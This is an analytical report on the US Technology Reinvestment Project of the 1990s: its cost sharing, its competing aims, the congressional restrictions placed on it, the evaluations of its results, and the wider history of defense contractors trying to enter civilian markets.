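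Applicants in 1993 had to provide evidence that their technology would be commercially sustained within five years without further federal money. In *Technology Reinvestment Project*, GAO testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Cooper (1995) regarded this emphasis on commercial products as the main difference between the TRP and earlier dual-use programs, which had left commercial development to industry. But reviewers had only plans to judge, and one speaker at the round table doubted that even most industry executives believed company projections five years ahead. The rule probably did more to exclude teams with no idea who their customers would be than to identify technologies that would sell. According to SSTI, researchers in a later DARPA-funded review counted 33 percent of the projects as already commercialized.

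### Who really paid

Nearly all recipients had to pay part of the cost, usually at least half. In two of the eight programs, the required share rose from 50 percent in the first year to 60 percent in the second and 70 percent after that. Cost sharing gave companies a reason to abandon work that was going badly. It also gave officials some evidence of a technology's commercial prospects, since a company that spends its own money on a technology presumably expects to sell something.

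That information is ambiguous, however, because the company most willing to pay may be the one that would have done the research anyway. Executives at the round table said that TRP money had made some investments much easier to approve, but that nobody could tell whether the companies would have gone ahead without it. Several losing teams told officials that they would continue without federal funds, though some planned a smaller effort.

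By early 1995, recipients had put up an average of $1.33 for every dollar from the TRP, so the TRP paid 43 percent of project costs. Its awards totaled $820 million, for projects worth $1.9 billion. In the first competition, recipients put up $1.40 for every TRP dollar, and the TRP's share was 42 percent.

It would be wrong to conclude that private companies paid the other 57 percent. Schmidt found several ways in which public money could count toward a recipient's share:

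- Four of the eight programs accepted funds from federal agencies other than the Pentagon.
- All eight treated money from state and local governments as private.
- Some contractors could count their own research projects, even though the Pentagon later reimbursed part of the expense as overhead on its weapons contracts.

A recipient might also claim the federal research tax credit on its share of the cost. The reimbursed research was the most disputed item. Trade associations argued that it was not a subsidy, because companies started these projects themselves and had not recovered all their costs.

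The table below shows an invented project with the average match. The tax credit is left out.

| Source | Amount | Part paid by the public |
|---|---|---|
| TRP grant | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| NASA grant | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| State government | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Company research, half of it reimbursed by the Pentagon | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Company cash and staff time | $630,000 | $0 |
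| Total | $2,330,000 | $1,500,000 |

The TRP nominally pays 43 percent of this project, but public sources pay 64 percent in total, including 60 percent from the federal government. With a match of $1.33 per TRP dollar, the public share rises above half once only one-eighth of the match comes from public sources.

TRP managers said they would favor applicants who offered their own cash, and they had enough proposals to do so. *Second to None* also described the $1.33 as non-federal money. If so, the average should not include anything like the NASA grant, but it could still include state money and reimbursed research. For the second competition, a new law let small firms count federal small-business research grants toward their share, so "non-federal" may not be strictly accurate. The true public share was probably higher than 43 percent, but it is impossible to say how much higher without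 a breakdown of the match.

### Hi-Shear's rescue tools

One small project shows how a good commercial decision could conflict with the reason for a grant. Hi-Shear Technology of Torrance, California, made detonators and other small explosive devices for weapons and spacecraft. Orders were falling, and the Pentagon did not want to lose a supplier. Hi-Shear proposed using its technology in rescue equipment to free people from crashed cars and collapsed buildings. It teamed up with the Torrance fire department on a $1.6 million project (including the company's share).

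The project became a showpiece. President Clinton praised Hi-Shear at a White House ceremony, and a local member of Congress campaigned at its headquarters, according to *Prime Target* (Los Angeles Times, 1995). The company developed two metal-cutting tools and was making and selling both by May 1995. It saw a possible market in the country's 32,000 fire departments.

But Hi-Shear had decided during the project that one piece of its equipment would make a better product without pyrotechnics, or at least that another technology suited it better. In February 1995 ARPA cut the project's funding by $254,000. If the government was paying half the cost, or $800,000, the cut was nearly a third of its contribution.

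The company continued some pyrotechnics work. According to NASA, the company's LifeShear cutter uses a miniature version of the cartridges that separated parts of the Space Shuttle, and is 70 percent cheaper and 50 percent lighter than older equipment. The project therefore kept some work for the specialists it was supposed to support, though less than ARPA had planned.

A fire department has no reason to care whether its rescue cutter preserves the country's supply of detonator experts. A company that listened to its new customers was doing what conversion advocates had always said defense firms must learn to do. For ARPA, though, the pyrotechnics were the military benefit, and a rescue tool without them was hard to justify in a defense budget.

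### Jobs or cheaper weapons

The same conflict ran through the whole program. White and colleagues record that people held three views of its purpose from the beginning. Some wanted economic growth above all. The legislation's main drafters also wanted to convert defense companies to commercial or dual-use production. William Perry and John Deutch, who became senior Pentagon officials under Clinton, wanted to merge the military and civilian industrial bases so that the Pentagon could buy better technology for less. The TRP's managers designed the program around this last aim.

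But the White House promoted the TRP as a jobs program. In April 1993, Clinton called it a key part of his conversion plan and gave it another name, "Operation Restore Jobs". Jay Stowsky, one of the editors of the round table's record, explained in *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) that Congress had defeated Clinton's economic stimulus plan and the administration needed something to show workers who were losing defense jobs. Labor and peace groups supported the TRP because they expected it to save manufacturing jobs.

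The Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) was far too small to offset the cuts in defense spending. Schmidt calculated that if the TRP continued at its 1993 level, it would add about $0.5 billion to the budget in 1997, when defense budget authority would be $77 billion lower than in 1992. Yet before officials had signed the first contracts, Congress asked the program to report on jobs created and company profits.

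The managers also doubted that conversion was possible. A page in *Second to None* headed "Dual Use Not 'Defense Conversion'" argues that most defense firms could not adapt their expensive, cost-plus way of working to commercial markets. This was a reason for the team rule, because it seemed easier to give a contractor a commercial partner than to turn it into a commercial company. Officials at the round table added that conversion was a decision for companies, and that the government did not have enough money to bring it about.

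The White House published this page in February 1995, when it was defending the TRP before a hostile Congress and had every reason to stress military benefits. But the managers had made the same argument in their mission statement of December 1992, where they described an integrated industrial base that would supply both affordable weapons and competitive commercial products. The law, however, also listed conversion, diversification and retraining among the things the programs should support. According to Cooper, ARPA judged proposals against all the law's objectives together, so nobody could later say which project served which objective.

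A project with BART, San Francisco's commuter railway, shows what the managers had in mind. The Army had developed a radio system that showed commanders where their units were, but gave it up because the locating equipment cost about $60,000 a vehicle. Hughes Aircraft, which had built the system, joined with BART and a maker of railway equipment to adapt it for tracking trains. The managers expected its cost to fall by at least 40 percent if transit agencies bought it in large numbers, and the Army said it would buy the system if the project met its cost goals.

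This military argument is coherent, but it depends on civilian customers, whom the TRP did nothing to provide. The project was also easy to ridicule because its title mentioned BART trains and not the Army. Critics in Congress and the press attacked it as a subway project in the defense budget.

### The turn toward military needs

Concern about the military value of such projects led a Senate subcommittee to ask GAO to examine them. GAO's staff picked 11 projects at random, nine in technology development, one in deployment and one in education. They counted a benefit as direct if the project addressed a specific military need, and as indirect if it would expand a commercial market to make military products cheaper or would preserve part of the defense industry.

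Six of the 11 projects had direct benefits. One was a lightweight generator that could power equipment in remote areas or serve as an auxiliary unit on a tank. The other five had indirect benefits and included Hi-Shear's rescue tools and an early internet marketplace that might help small defense firms bid for more contracts. ARPA officials agreed that deployment and education projects could help the military only indirectly, so the fairer count is six of the nine technology development projects.

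The sample was too small to support firm conclusions about some 250 projects. Even if we treat it as a simple random sample, the true share of directly military projects could be anywhere from about a quarter to more than four-fifths. The categories also overlapped. GAO classed a project on uncooled infrared sensors as direct because soldiers needed cheap night vision. But the price would fall partly because drivers, police and firefighters also bought the sensors, and GAO defined that kind of benefit as indirect.

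Some projects also depended on the Pentagon changing its own rules. One team was testing recyclable steel pellets for stripping paint from ships, which would be cheaper and cleaner than existing methods, but Navy regulations did not allow the pellets.

Congress began to tighten its control of the TRP before Republicans won the November 1994 elections. That September, the Democratic Congress barred the Pentagon from committing the TRP's 1995 money until senior officials from the military services became full members of the TRP council. It also required the services to take a full part in choosing technologies and judging proposals. Until then, the services' staff had reviewed proposals and managed projects, but the services had no seats on the council and no power to choose technologies.

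The Republican Congress added two more conditions in April 1995. The Pentagon had to certify that representatives of the military services held a majority on the selection panels. It also had to send Congress a report on every new project and the military need it addressed.

ARPA changed the 1995 competition accordingly. It reduced the number of technologies from 13 to eight and paired its managers with military ones in six of them. It asked only for technology development projects, dropping deployment and education because officials considered them less relevant to defense. The Commerce Department had taken over deployment in 1994, so small manufacturers could still get help, but as part of a general program for industry. The TRP had lost the programs that originally received 46 percent of its money, including the one that helped defense firms learn civilian management and marketing.

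Stowsky also thought that military control was risky because managers who had to justify each project by its unique value to defense would favor features that only the military wanted. This had happened in earlier dual-use programs, and some manufacturers had built separate production lines for the military version. The conditions that Congress imposed to protect the defense budget could therefore defeat the purpose of dual-use research, which was to avoid paying for a separate military industry.

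### How the program ended

Both Congresses restricted the TRP, but the Republican one cut its 1995 budget. The Democratic Congress had provided $472 million for 1993 and $404 million for 1994, a decline broadly in line with Clinton's plans. It then raised the amount to $443 million for 1995, and in October 1994 officials announced a third competition worth $415 million. In February 1995 the White House still reported the full $443 million and asked for $500 million for 1996. By May, Cooper was speaking of reduced funding for 1995 projects. Some Republicans wanted to abolish the program.

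The TRP held its last competition in 1995 and ended with fiscal 1996, on September 30, 1996. Its successor, which began the next day, also paid for dual-use research, but it had a clearer military purpose and left out deployment, education and regional alliances. The Pentagon thus kept the idea of using civilian technology in weapons but gave up most of what had made the TRP look like a conversion program.

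Few people outside the administration had much reason to defend the Technology Reinvestment Project. Labor and peace groups had lost interest once they saw that it would not replace lost jobs. Defense contractors did not always welcome a rule that brought commercial firms into their business. The grants were also small, averaging $2.9 million per project in the first competition, or about $380,000 for each participant. Companies had to compete for the money, match it and submit to regular reviews. Many of them preferred the tax incentives Republicans were offering, which were larger and easier to get.

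Stowsky also blamed the program's merit-based awards for its weak support in Congress. Because the council ignored the list of favored projects, members could not use the TRP to reward their districts, and few of them had a stake in its survival. By contrast, the Commerce Department's advice centers for manufacturers had spread to more than 40 sites in over 30 states, and the same Republican Congress that cut the TRP gave them more money.

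## Judging whether the Technology Reinvestment Project worked

People judged the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) by four standards: whether the military used the technologies, whether they sold commercially, whether the grants created jobs, and whether defense contractors moved into civilian markets. A project can meet some of these standards and miss the others. Suppose a missile maker and a camera company develop a cheap heat sensor, which the camera company manufactures in Malaysia and sells to the Army and to fire departments. The project meets the first two standards, but it has created few American jobs, and the missile maker still sells only missiles.

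Most evaluators used the first two standards. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a nonprofit research group, counted technologies that had reached the military or the market. Michael Oden, Greg Bischak and Christine Evans-Klock of the National Commission for Economic Conversion and Disarmament asked how many projects had a military focus, as GAO had done with its sample of 11 projects.

Powers and Markusen judged the program by jobs and were disappointed, though they had no count of the jobs it created. Unions had won the right to apply for grants but had failed to make job retention a criterion for awards, or to get extra money for companies that kept or added jobs. Most of the early jobs were in research, because the technologies were years away from production.

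Nobody seems to have measured whether the contractors in the program became less dependent on defense. Jay Stowsky wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that conversion was never a specific objective of the TRP, although the law listed it among the program's aims.

### The Potomac Institute's reviews

The Potomac Institute studied the program twice, both times with money from DARPA, the agency that had run it. For the institute's *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996), a panel of four retired generals and admirals and three civilians used case studies, interviews and a questionnaire sent to every company in the technology development projects. Few products were finished, so the panel had "to substitute extrapolation for hard data". It concluded that dual-use development could greatly improve military equipment and make it cheaper, and that the Pentagon should eventually make it the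 main way of developing and buying things. One of its criticisms was that, although most projects addressed some military need, that need had seldom come from the people who would use the equipment.

The second study, *A Review of the Technology Reinvestment Project*, covered 112 of the 133 technology development projects. SSTI's *TRP Review Finds Benefits* gives its main results:

- Companies had already commercialized 33 percent of the projects, and the reviewers expected another 61 percent to reach the market soon.
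- The military success rate was 33 percent, against an estimated 18 percent for ordinary military research.
- The program's businesslike methods appealed to 93 percent of the participating companies and consortia.

In the preface to its study, the Potomac Institute named the Pentagon's research directorate as a second sponsor and thanked two former managers of the TRP for their insight. Much of the information came from participating companies and the officials who oversaw their projects. They knew the work best but also had reasons to be hopeful about it.

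The review counted 37 of 112 projects, or 33 percent, as commercial successes. If all 21 of the missing projects had failed, the rate would fall to 28 percent. The review also left out the deployment and education projects, which by the institute's count received $293 million of the TRP's $1,139 million. These included the advice services for defense firms entering civilian markets.

The meaning of "commercialized" is unclear. SSTI did not report sales or profits, so a product that sold a dozen units may have counted the same as one that sold thousands. The military standard is a little clearer. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson 2001), a later Potomac Institute study that DARPA also paid for, counted a technology as a success once it was part of a fielded system or of a major system still in development. The TRP review may well have used a similar rule. But Richardson also described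 the TRP's 33 percent as a rate "projected" in 1996, so it was at least partly a forecast of what the military would adopt.

### Where the 18 percent came from

The 18 percent figure probably came from data on commercial industry. Richardson relied on a 1997 article by Stevens and Burley, which estimated how often companies' new products succeed from each stage of development. The rate was 11 percent for "significant developments", 25 percent for "major developments" and 59 percent for products that companies had launched. Richardson thought the TRP's projects fell between significant and major developments, and so expected between 18 percent (the midpoint of 11 and 25) and 25 percent of them to succeed.

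If the TRP review got its 18 percent in the same way, it was comparing a forecast of military adoption with the market success rate of private companies' products. The comparison would then contain no data on ordinary military research.

Richardson had data on 18 DARPA programs that began in fiscal 1991. Twelve of them, or 67 percent, had produced something the military adopted, which was twice the TRP's rate. Nine of the 18 were consortia or aimed specifically to get a product into use. Of the other nine, five succeeded, or 56 percent.

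This comparison is unfair to the TRP, however. The researchers could follow the 1991 programs for up to ten years, and they searched thoroughly for successes. Their earlier, lighter search had found only six of the 12 successes. By that count, the 1991 programs would have succeeded in six cases out of 18, or 33 percent, the same as the TRP. Because the result depends so much on how thorough the search is, I would not put weight on a gap between 33 and 18 percent.

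DARPA still had no firm baseline success rate two decades later. GAO (2015) tried to assess 150 programs the agency completed between 2010 and 2014, but found DARPA's definitions of success too inconsistent to produce a reliable rate.

The expected 61 percent is also hard to believe. Added to the 33 percent already commercialized, it implies that 94 percent of the projects would reach the market. By Stevens and Burley's figures, 25 percent of companies' major developments succeed and 59 percent of launched products do, which implies that companies launch only about 42 percent of their major developments. The TRP's teams had won a demanding competition, so they might have done better than average, but hardly that much better.

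There seems to be no later count to check the 61 percent against. When Richardson discussed the TRP again in 2001, he repeated the 1996 projection and added a few individual cases. He complained that DARPA, like most defense organizations, did a poor job of counting its successes, but suggested there might be "method in this madness", because Congress had misread such numbers in the past.

### How military the projects were

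Oden, Bischak and Evans-Klock judged the program less favorably in a 1996 paper. According to Powers and Markusen, the three researchers found that over 80 percent of the TRP's projects up to then had a strong defense focus, and estimated that 20 percent of the program's $1.4 billion for 1993 to 1997, or $280 million, went to civilian technology. Powers, writing as Laura Wolf-Powers, later repeated the 20 percent figure in The American Prospect without mentioning that it was an estimate.

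It is safer to treat these two figures, one for projects and the other for dollars, as one finding. Twenty percent of $1.4 billion is exactly $280 million, so somebody may have calculated the dollar figure by applying the civilian share of projects to the whole budget. A 1996 paper also could not have reported how the TRP's money for 1997 was spent.

That finding is consistent with the Potomac Institute's results, because a project's focus is different from its outcome. If 80 percent of the projects had a strong defense focus and the military was going to adopt 33 percent, then more than half of the defense-focused projects were not expected to end up in military use. A defense-focused project could also sell to civilians. If a fifth of the 112 projects in the review were civilian, or about 22, then at least 15 of the 37 that companies had commercialized must have had a strong defense focus.

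The main disagreement is over whether the 80 percent figure reflects well on the TRP. Oden and his colleagues took it to mean that a program for dual-use technology had mostly produced military technology, but a Pentagon official could have cited it as evidence that the TRP was spending defense money properly.

### What would have happened without the grants

None of these figures measures additionality, which is how much happened only because of a program. Suppose the government gives $5 million to each of 100 projects, and 33 have products on sale by 1998. Suppose also that without the grants, 20 of the 33 would still have had products on sale by then, eight would have had them two years later, and five would never have had them.

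| | On sale by 1998 | On sale by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| With the grants | 33 | 33 |
| Without the grants | 20 | 28 |
| Difference | 13 | 5 |

Only five products would not have existed without the grants, which works out to $100 million each. The grants also brought eight products to market two years early, which is worth something, and possibly a great deal if one of them is a sensor that lets soldiers see at night. These results would usually be reported as a 33 percent success rate and a cost of about $15 million per product, but those figures include products that would have existed anyway. The measured effect also depends on the date. An evaluator would find 13 extra products in 1998 but only five in 2000, because by then the other eight would have reached the market without the grants.

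The TRP's recipients gave mixed evidence on whether they would have made the same investments without the grants. According to Stowsky, many volunteered that the grant had only sped up an investment they were already planning. Most consortia told the Potomac Institute's panel that they would not have undertaken their projects without the government, "at least to the magnitude" of the TRP effort. Both can be true, since a company might plan a small project and use a grant to make it bigger and faster. But both accounts rely on what recipients chose to tell people, and a company answering a questionnaire has an obvious reason to say that the money mattered when its sponsor is paying for the study.

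Stowsky thought that trying to prove additionality could push managers toward purely military technology, just as military control could, because the research that is easiest to defend as additional is research no commercial company would pay for. He thought it would be better to justify the grants by how much they sped up development, though he conceded that a country can sometimes do better by letting foreigners pay for the early work and adopting the technology after they have made the mistakes.

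### The missing comparison

Asking recipients what they would have done without funding is a weak test. A better test would have compared them with applicants who narrowly missed a grant. The TRP was well suited to this because its first competition funded none of the "recommended" proposals. The best of these were presumably almost as good as the weakest winners, so a large difference in how the two groups later fared would be decent evidence that the grants had an effect.

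An evaluator would have had to:

1. Keep the reviewers' scores and the contact details of the losing teams.
2. Decide in advance what to count, such as sales, military purchases, jobs, and each contractor's dependence on defense.
3. Ask both groups the same questions at fixed dates, perhaps five and ten years after the awards.
4. Record any other public money that either group received.

Even then, the results would have been rough. An evaluator needs about 130 projects in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as 33 versus 18 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. The TRP funded 133 technology development projects in total, and only some were close to the cutoff. Combining all three competitions would have helped, but the criteria changed between them.

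The program also affected losing teams. Stowsky noted that several teams formed to apply for a grant stayed together after losing and won money in a later round. An evaluator would have to decide how to classify them. If the competition also helped teams that never won, by introducing companies to each other, comparing them with winners would understate what the program had achieved.

Nobody appears to have made this comparison. The Potomac Institute's case studies, questionnaire and review all dealt with the winners. In a history of the program, the institute warned that its statistics, such as the number of applicants, "do not support any real measures of success or failure".

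The Commerce Department did more to follow up its Advanced Technology Program, a separate program of research grants to industry. It published short case studies of completed projects in batches of 50, gave each project a star rating, and listed its reasons for terminating others. Such case studies cannot show whether the work would have happened without the grants, but a similar series for the TRP would at least have shown what happened to the 61 percent.

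### What became of some of the technologies

Without such a series, successes are much easier to trace than failures. Richardson documented more than 120 DARPA technologies that the military had adopted since 1958, but did not try to document every technology it had not adopted.

His account of uncooled infrared sensors is probably the best case for the TRP. These sensors detect heat without the cryogenic cooling that older ones needed, so they are lighter and cheaper, though they perform somewhat less well. An Army laboratory began the work, and DARPA took it up in the late 1980s. When military budgets fell, the companies became less willing to continue, and the TRP gave them a way to look for civilian buyers. The Army wanted the sensors mainly for driving at night. By 1997 commercial sales had reached about 3,000 units, to customers such as the police, and Cadillac later offered a sensor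 as an option on its 2000 DeVille.

The TRP deserves only part of the credit. It and its successor program spent about $34 million on the sensors, out of roughly $150 million from DARPA and the Army laboratory. But that money was especially likely to make a difference because it came when the companies might otherwise have given up.

A project at Lucent Technologies did better commercially, but its military benefit was small. Lucent developed a module that converts light signals into electrical ones, and aimed it at the market for bringing optical fiber into homes. Richardson reported that by 1996 the company had negotiated a $6 billion contract with the Japanese firm NTT. The Army used the module in gyroscopes for its Bradley fighting vehicles and saved about $400 per vehicle. Fitting all 6,500 Bradleys would save $2.6 million, while the average technology development project cost the TRP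 more than $6 million. The Navy was also testing the gyroscope in a guided munition, so the savings could have grown. But given the size of the commercial market, Lucent may not have needed the grant.

The TRP's work on hybrid vehicles was less successful. It paid for work on a turbo alternator, a small, efficient power source for hybrid engines. The military wanted tank engines that gave off less heat, which would make them harder for infrared sensors to detect, and the civilian version was meant for city buses. The Potomac Institute's panel praised hybrid vehicles as one of the best-planned parts of the program. But as Stowsky pointed out in early 1997, there was no plan to require or even encourage federal, state or local agencies to buy the civilian versions. That December, Toyota began selling the Prius, the first mass-produced hybrid car, which used an ordinary piston engine rather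 than a turbo alternator.

The TRP also funded three ways of manufacturing advanced displays cheaply, when Japanese firms dominated the market. The Pentagon wanted screens that worked in deserts and in the Arctic, could be read in sunlight and in night combat, and came in nonstandard sizes. Stowsky saw no obvious commercial value in these features and feared the result would be a subsidized industry with only military customers. Mass production of flat-panel displays stayed in East Asia, so American manufacturers never got the large civilian sales that were supposed to make the military's screens cheap.

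## Moving a defense contractor into civilian markets

A research grant could help a contractor develop a civilian product, but the company still had to make the product at a competitive price and find buyers. Few of the largest contractors planned to try very hard. DRI/McGraw-Hill, an economic consultancy, studied how the 25 largest prime contractors would respond to the cuts for the Defense Conversion Commission. *Defense Drawdown* (Platt 1993), an annex to the commission's report, summarized the results. The companies considered the cuts permanent but were in no financial danger. They would enter civilian markets only through "modest commercial ventures" close to what they already did well.

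Contractors' plans depended on how much of their revenue came from defense and space work. DRI expected every company with a share of 70 percent or more, except General Dynamics, to merge with similar defense businesses or buy them. Companies with a share between 30 and 70 percent had more choice. They could strengthen their main defense lines, sell them, or invest the profits from existing orders in civilian work. In the short term, DRI expected contractors to cut spending on their self-funded research, money they would have needed to develop new civilian products.

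A company that did want civilian sales could reuse a plant, adapt a military technology, sell to civilian agencies, or buy a business that already had customers. It could also leave defense altogether. Contractors had tried all of these before 1990, and executives remembered the failures best.

### Reusing a plant

Boeing's helicopter division, Boeing Vertol, lost orders as the Vietnam War wound down and turned to streetcars. According to *Defense Companies*, it won an order in 1973 for 230 cars for Boston and San Francisco. It accepted a tight schedule for Boston that left no time to test the new design in service. The first cars began running in January 1977, and within weeks they had problems with their brakes and other major parts. Boeing made more than 65 design changes in the first year, never delivered the last 40 of Boston's cars, and lost tens of millions of dollars.

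Boeing then got the design right. The San Francisco cars were reliable, and so were 200 cars it built for Chicago under a contract with a long testing period. But the company left the business at the end of the 1970s. Nearly all the production workers on the streetcars had come from the helicopter line, so this was conversion in the narrow sense, but on a very small scale. The work never employed more than 550 people, at a plant that had employed 13,000 during the war.

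Rohr, which made housings for aircraft engines, did worse. It bid less than its expected costs for San Francisco's BART trains to establish itself in the market, and tried to advance well beyond existing technology. Its cars for BART and the Washington subway arrived late and had persistent brake and door faults. Rohr gave up in 1976.

Ingalls Shipbuilding, in Mississippi, had better results with products closer to what it knew. As its Navy contracts ran out in the late 1970s, it repaired Navy ships, then offshore drilling rigs, and then licensed a rig design. It held a tenth of the rig market from 1979 to 1982, which kept several thousand people at work. It also tried railcars, but demand was much weaker than expected. Even with these ventures, employment at the yard fell from 25,000 to 12,000.

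### Adapting a military technology

AM General made the Humvee, one of the few military vehicles that civilians wanted with few changes. The company announced a civilian version, the Hummer, in June 1991, soon after the Gulf War had made the vehicle famous. The Pentagon paid $26,000 for a Humvee, and AM General planned to charge civilians $40,500 to $44,000. Edmunds, a car-buying guide, dates the first sales to 1992. General Motors bought the rights to the brand in 1999 and developed its own Hummers, while AM General kept building the original model for GM until June 2006. *Hummer Breakoff*, a company history by Jones, explains that AM General then dropped the model to concentrate on military vehicles.

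The civilian Hummer was a commercial success that stayed on the market for fourteen years, but it did not turn AM General into a civilian company. Few contractors could have copied it. The Gulf War had given the vehicle free publicity, and AM General came from the car industry. It had been part of American Motors, which owned Jeep, and had made city buses.

Other technologies reached civilian markets only after employees took them out of the company that had developed them. General Electric (GE) had a device that could detect a submarine's diesel smoke from as far as 100 miles away. Its engineers wanted to adapt the device to monitor air pollution, but GE declined. In 1969 six of them left with 20 lab workers and founded Environment One. They paid $20,000 plus a royalty for the patents on the device and on a sewage pump. By the early 1990s the company was selling $12 million of products a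 year. Spinoffs like this can create new jobs, but they do little for the workers who stay at the old plant.

### Selling to civilian agencies

Many contractors preferred to sell to another part of the government, because they already understood how agencies buy. Weidenbaum (1969), in *Diversification into Civilian Public Sector Markets*, had already surveyed defense and space companies that had tried this. By 1991 Martin Marietta was in charge of engineering for a $16 billion upgrade of the country's air traffic and weather systems. It also sold mail-sorting machines to the Postal Service and software to the Social Security Administration. *Defense Companies* describes this route as promising for workers, since many of them could keep doing similar work in the same place.

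Small firms also replaced military work with contracts from civilian agencies. The Los Angeles Times' *Defense Suppliers Sharpen Survival Skills Amid Cuts* (1993) describes a security company in Anaheim that lost contracts at several military bases and laid off about 200 guards. It then won contracts to guard tax offices and immigration detention centers, and by 1991 these agencies provided nearly half of its government business. A guard does much the same job at a tax office as at a naval shipyard. But KM Records, in Burbank, pressed vinyl records for Armed Forces Radio after most civilians had switched to tapes and compact discs, and its manager expected to close if the military orders ended.

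Civilian agencies could be unreliable customers, however. General Dynamics won the lead role in designing magnets for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant physics experiment in Texas, but Congress canceled the project in 1993.

### Buying a civilian business or leaving defense

A contractor can avoid having to learn a new trade by buying a company that already has a working product. Raytheon succeeded this way when it bought Amana. Grumman's 1978 purchase of the bus maker Flxible from Rohr failed because the new bus that came with it, which Rohr had designed, was defective. The frame of one bus snapped in New York, inspectors found other parts likely to crack, and Grumman agreed to refit about 2,900 buses. It sold Flxible in 1983.

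General Dynamics instead chose to remain a defense company. In 1991 it planned to sell Cessna, the small-aircraft maker it had bought five years earlier, and to cut its workforce from a peak of 105,400 in 1987 to 63,000 by the end of 1994.

A corporation can leave defense by selling or spinning off its military business, but the business itself usually stays in defense. Honeywell spun off defense operations as Alliant Techsystems, which then depended on defense and space work for all its revenue. Westinghouse's electronics division, which did about three-quarters of the company's defense work, had planned to raise its sales outside the Pentagon from 27 percent of the total in 1990 to half by 1995. Westinghouse sold its defense electronics business to Northrop Grumman, which depended heavily on the military. Such a deal makes the seller more civilian without requiring any plant or worker to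 switch to civilian work.

### Obstacles inside the firm

Defense contractors' overhead was too high for civilian markets. The table below compares two invented plants, one defense and one civilian, that make the same metal cabinet. Both pay the same for materials and labor, but the defense plant also pays for auditors, security staff and underused buildings.

| Per cabinet | Commercial plant | Defense plant |
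|---|---|---|
| Materials | $100 | $100 |
| Labor | $100 | $100 |
| Overhead | $100 | $250 |
| Total cost | $300 | $450 |
| Price civilians will pay | $330 | $330 |
| Profit or loss | $30 profit | $120 loss |

On a cost-plus contract, the Pentagon would reimburse the cabinet's $450 cost and add a fee. A civilian customer pays $330. If the plant has idle machines and the company covers its own overhead, the sale can still help, because $330 covers materials and labor and leaves $130 toward overhead the company has to pay anyway. But if the Pentagon has been reimbursing that overhead, it stops paying the $250 that the accountants assign to the cabinet, and the sale leaves the company $120 worse off.

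Most companies dealt with this by keeping their civilian and military businesses apart. That requires enough civilian orders to support a separate division. Allied Signal, which made aircraft equipment, was the leading North American supplier of electronic controls for transit vehicles for about 15 years but barely broke even. Its transit orders were too irregular to support a separate division, so the work stayed in the aerospace business, where managers gave too little attention to cost. Separation also defeats much of the purpose of conversion, because a civilian division with its own plants and staff has little use for the military ones. GE's aircraft engine division combined everything except marketing, but civilian and military jet engines are unusually similar.

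Engineers used to military work also tended to build more than a civilian customer needed. GE developed a remote-controlled arm for the Navy that let its operator feel the resistance of whatever it touched. Exxon considered it for undersea maintenance but found it too sophisticated. GE sold the technology to a small submarine company, which successfully made a simpler and cheaper version.

High standards did not guarantee reliability. Grumman tested its bus as an aerospace company would, with computer analysis, a test to destruction and a "torture track", but did not run it for long on ordinary city streets with potholes.

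Marketing was the other major weakness of defense contractors. A Raytheon engineer invented the microwave oven from the company's radar work just after the Second World War, but Raytheon sold the expensive ovens mostly to hospitals and restaurants. It made no serious effort to make them affordable for households until it bought Amana. A Raytheon executive explained, "We knew almost nothing about commercial marketing."

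A government can do little about these habits directly. It can pay for training, or for a partnership with a commercial company as the TRP did, but managers have to decide to change. The government can do more about overhead, since the Pentagon's rules caused some of it.

### Obstacles outside the firm

The Pentagon could also change its rules on technical data. It always took the right to use a contractor's data for its own operations and maintenance, which companies accepted. But it often also demanded the right to show the data to other firms, so they could bid to make spare parts or the next batch. Those firms were supposed to use the data only for that job, but this was hard to enforce. A company that put its best civilian technology into a weapon could therefore end up showing a competitor how to make that technology.

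There is a conflict here, because wider access to data lets the Pentagon get competing bids. The Bush administration proposed new rules in 1990 and withdrew them after industry objected. Congress then told the Pentagon to set up a committee, with companies among its members, to redraft the rules.

Another rule made companies repay part of the Pentagon's development costs when they sold a product based on military technology to anyone other than the US government. If the Pentagon spent $50 million developing a sensor and the company expected to sell 10,000 in total, the company would owe $5,000 on each one it sold to an airline. That is a heavy charge if airlines can buy such a sensor elsewhere for $20,000. The rule applied to any product that took at least a tenth of its content from the military system. In 1991 the administration proposed raising this threshold to half and exempting some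 smaller programs. Congress had required repayment only for major weapons sold to foreign governments, so the Pentagon could have relaxed the rule further without a new law.

Better rules would not have helped a company whose natural civilian market was already well supplied. American shipyards had 69 merchant ships under construction in 1980 and none from 1988 through 1990, according to Platt. Harvey Sapolsky and Eugene Gholz, in *Eliminating Excess Defense Production* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), noted that a commercial tanker cost about $40 million. The Newport News shipyard was building two aircraft carriers at $4 billion each, so it would have needed orders for 200 tankers to replace them. Large Russian defense plants had switched to making milking machines and diapers, but Russia had shortages of such goods. Sapolsky and Gholz saw no comparable shortages in the United States.

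Subcontractors had an easier time. A machine shop can often make parts for trucks with the tools it used for tanks. Sundstrand, which made aircraft components, cut defense from as much as 60 percent of its work to 25 percent between 1985 and 1990. It benefited from a boom in commercial aircraft that coincided with the end of the Cold War. Even companies that assembled military planes took on work for Boeing and McDonnell Douglas airliners, or planned to.

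New ventures also need money, and many contractors were short of it. Northrop and McDonnell Douglas reportedly lost $750 million of their own on a failed bid for a new fighter. In late 1990, aerospace shares sold for five to eight times annual earnings, compared with 13 to 14 for the Dow Jones companies, so issuing stock was an expensive way to raise money.

### The case for shrinking instead

Murray Weidenbaum grew more skeptical of conversion over time. His *Strategies for Diversification of Defense/Space Companies* (1967) gave contractors guidelines for using their skills in other markets and called this approach positive. *The Weak Case for Conversion Legislation* (1990) concluded that moving defense technology to civilian uses would be difficult and undesirable as public policy. In *The Future Of The U.S. Defense Industry* (1992), he wrote that past attempts to enter commercial markets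 had produced many failures and "few, if any, successes". He advised contractors to merge, sell assets, close unneeded plants and ignore the pleas for conversion.

He argued that contractors lacked almost everything a civilian business needs, from knowledge of customers to methods of production and finance. A contractor that starts making buses competes with companies that have made them for decades, and it does so with money from shareholders who could buy stock in a bus company themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Call to Conversion* (1992) reports that Kenneth Adelman and Norman Augustine, the head of Martin Marietta, described companies' return to their old products after the Second World War as reconversion, not conversion.

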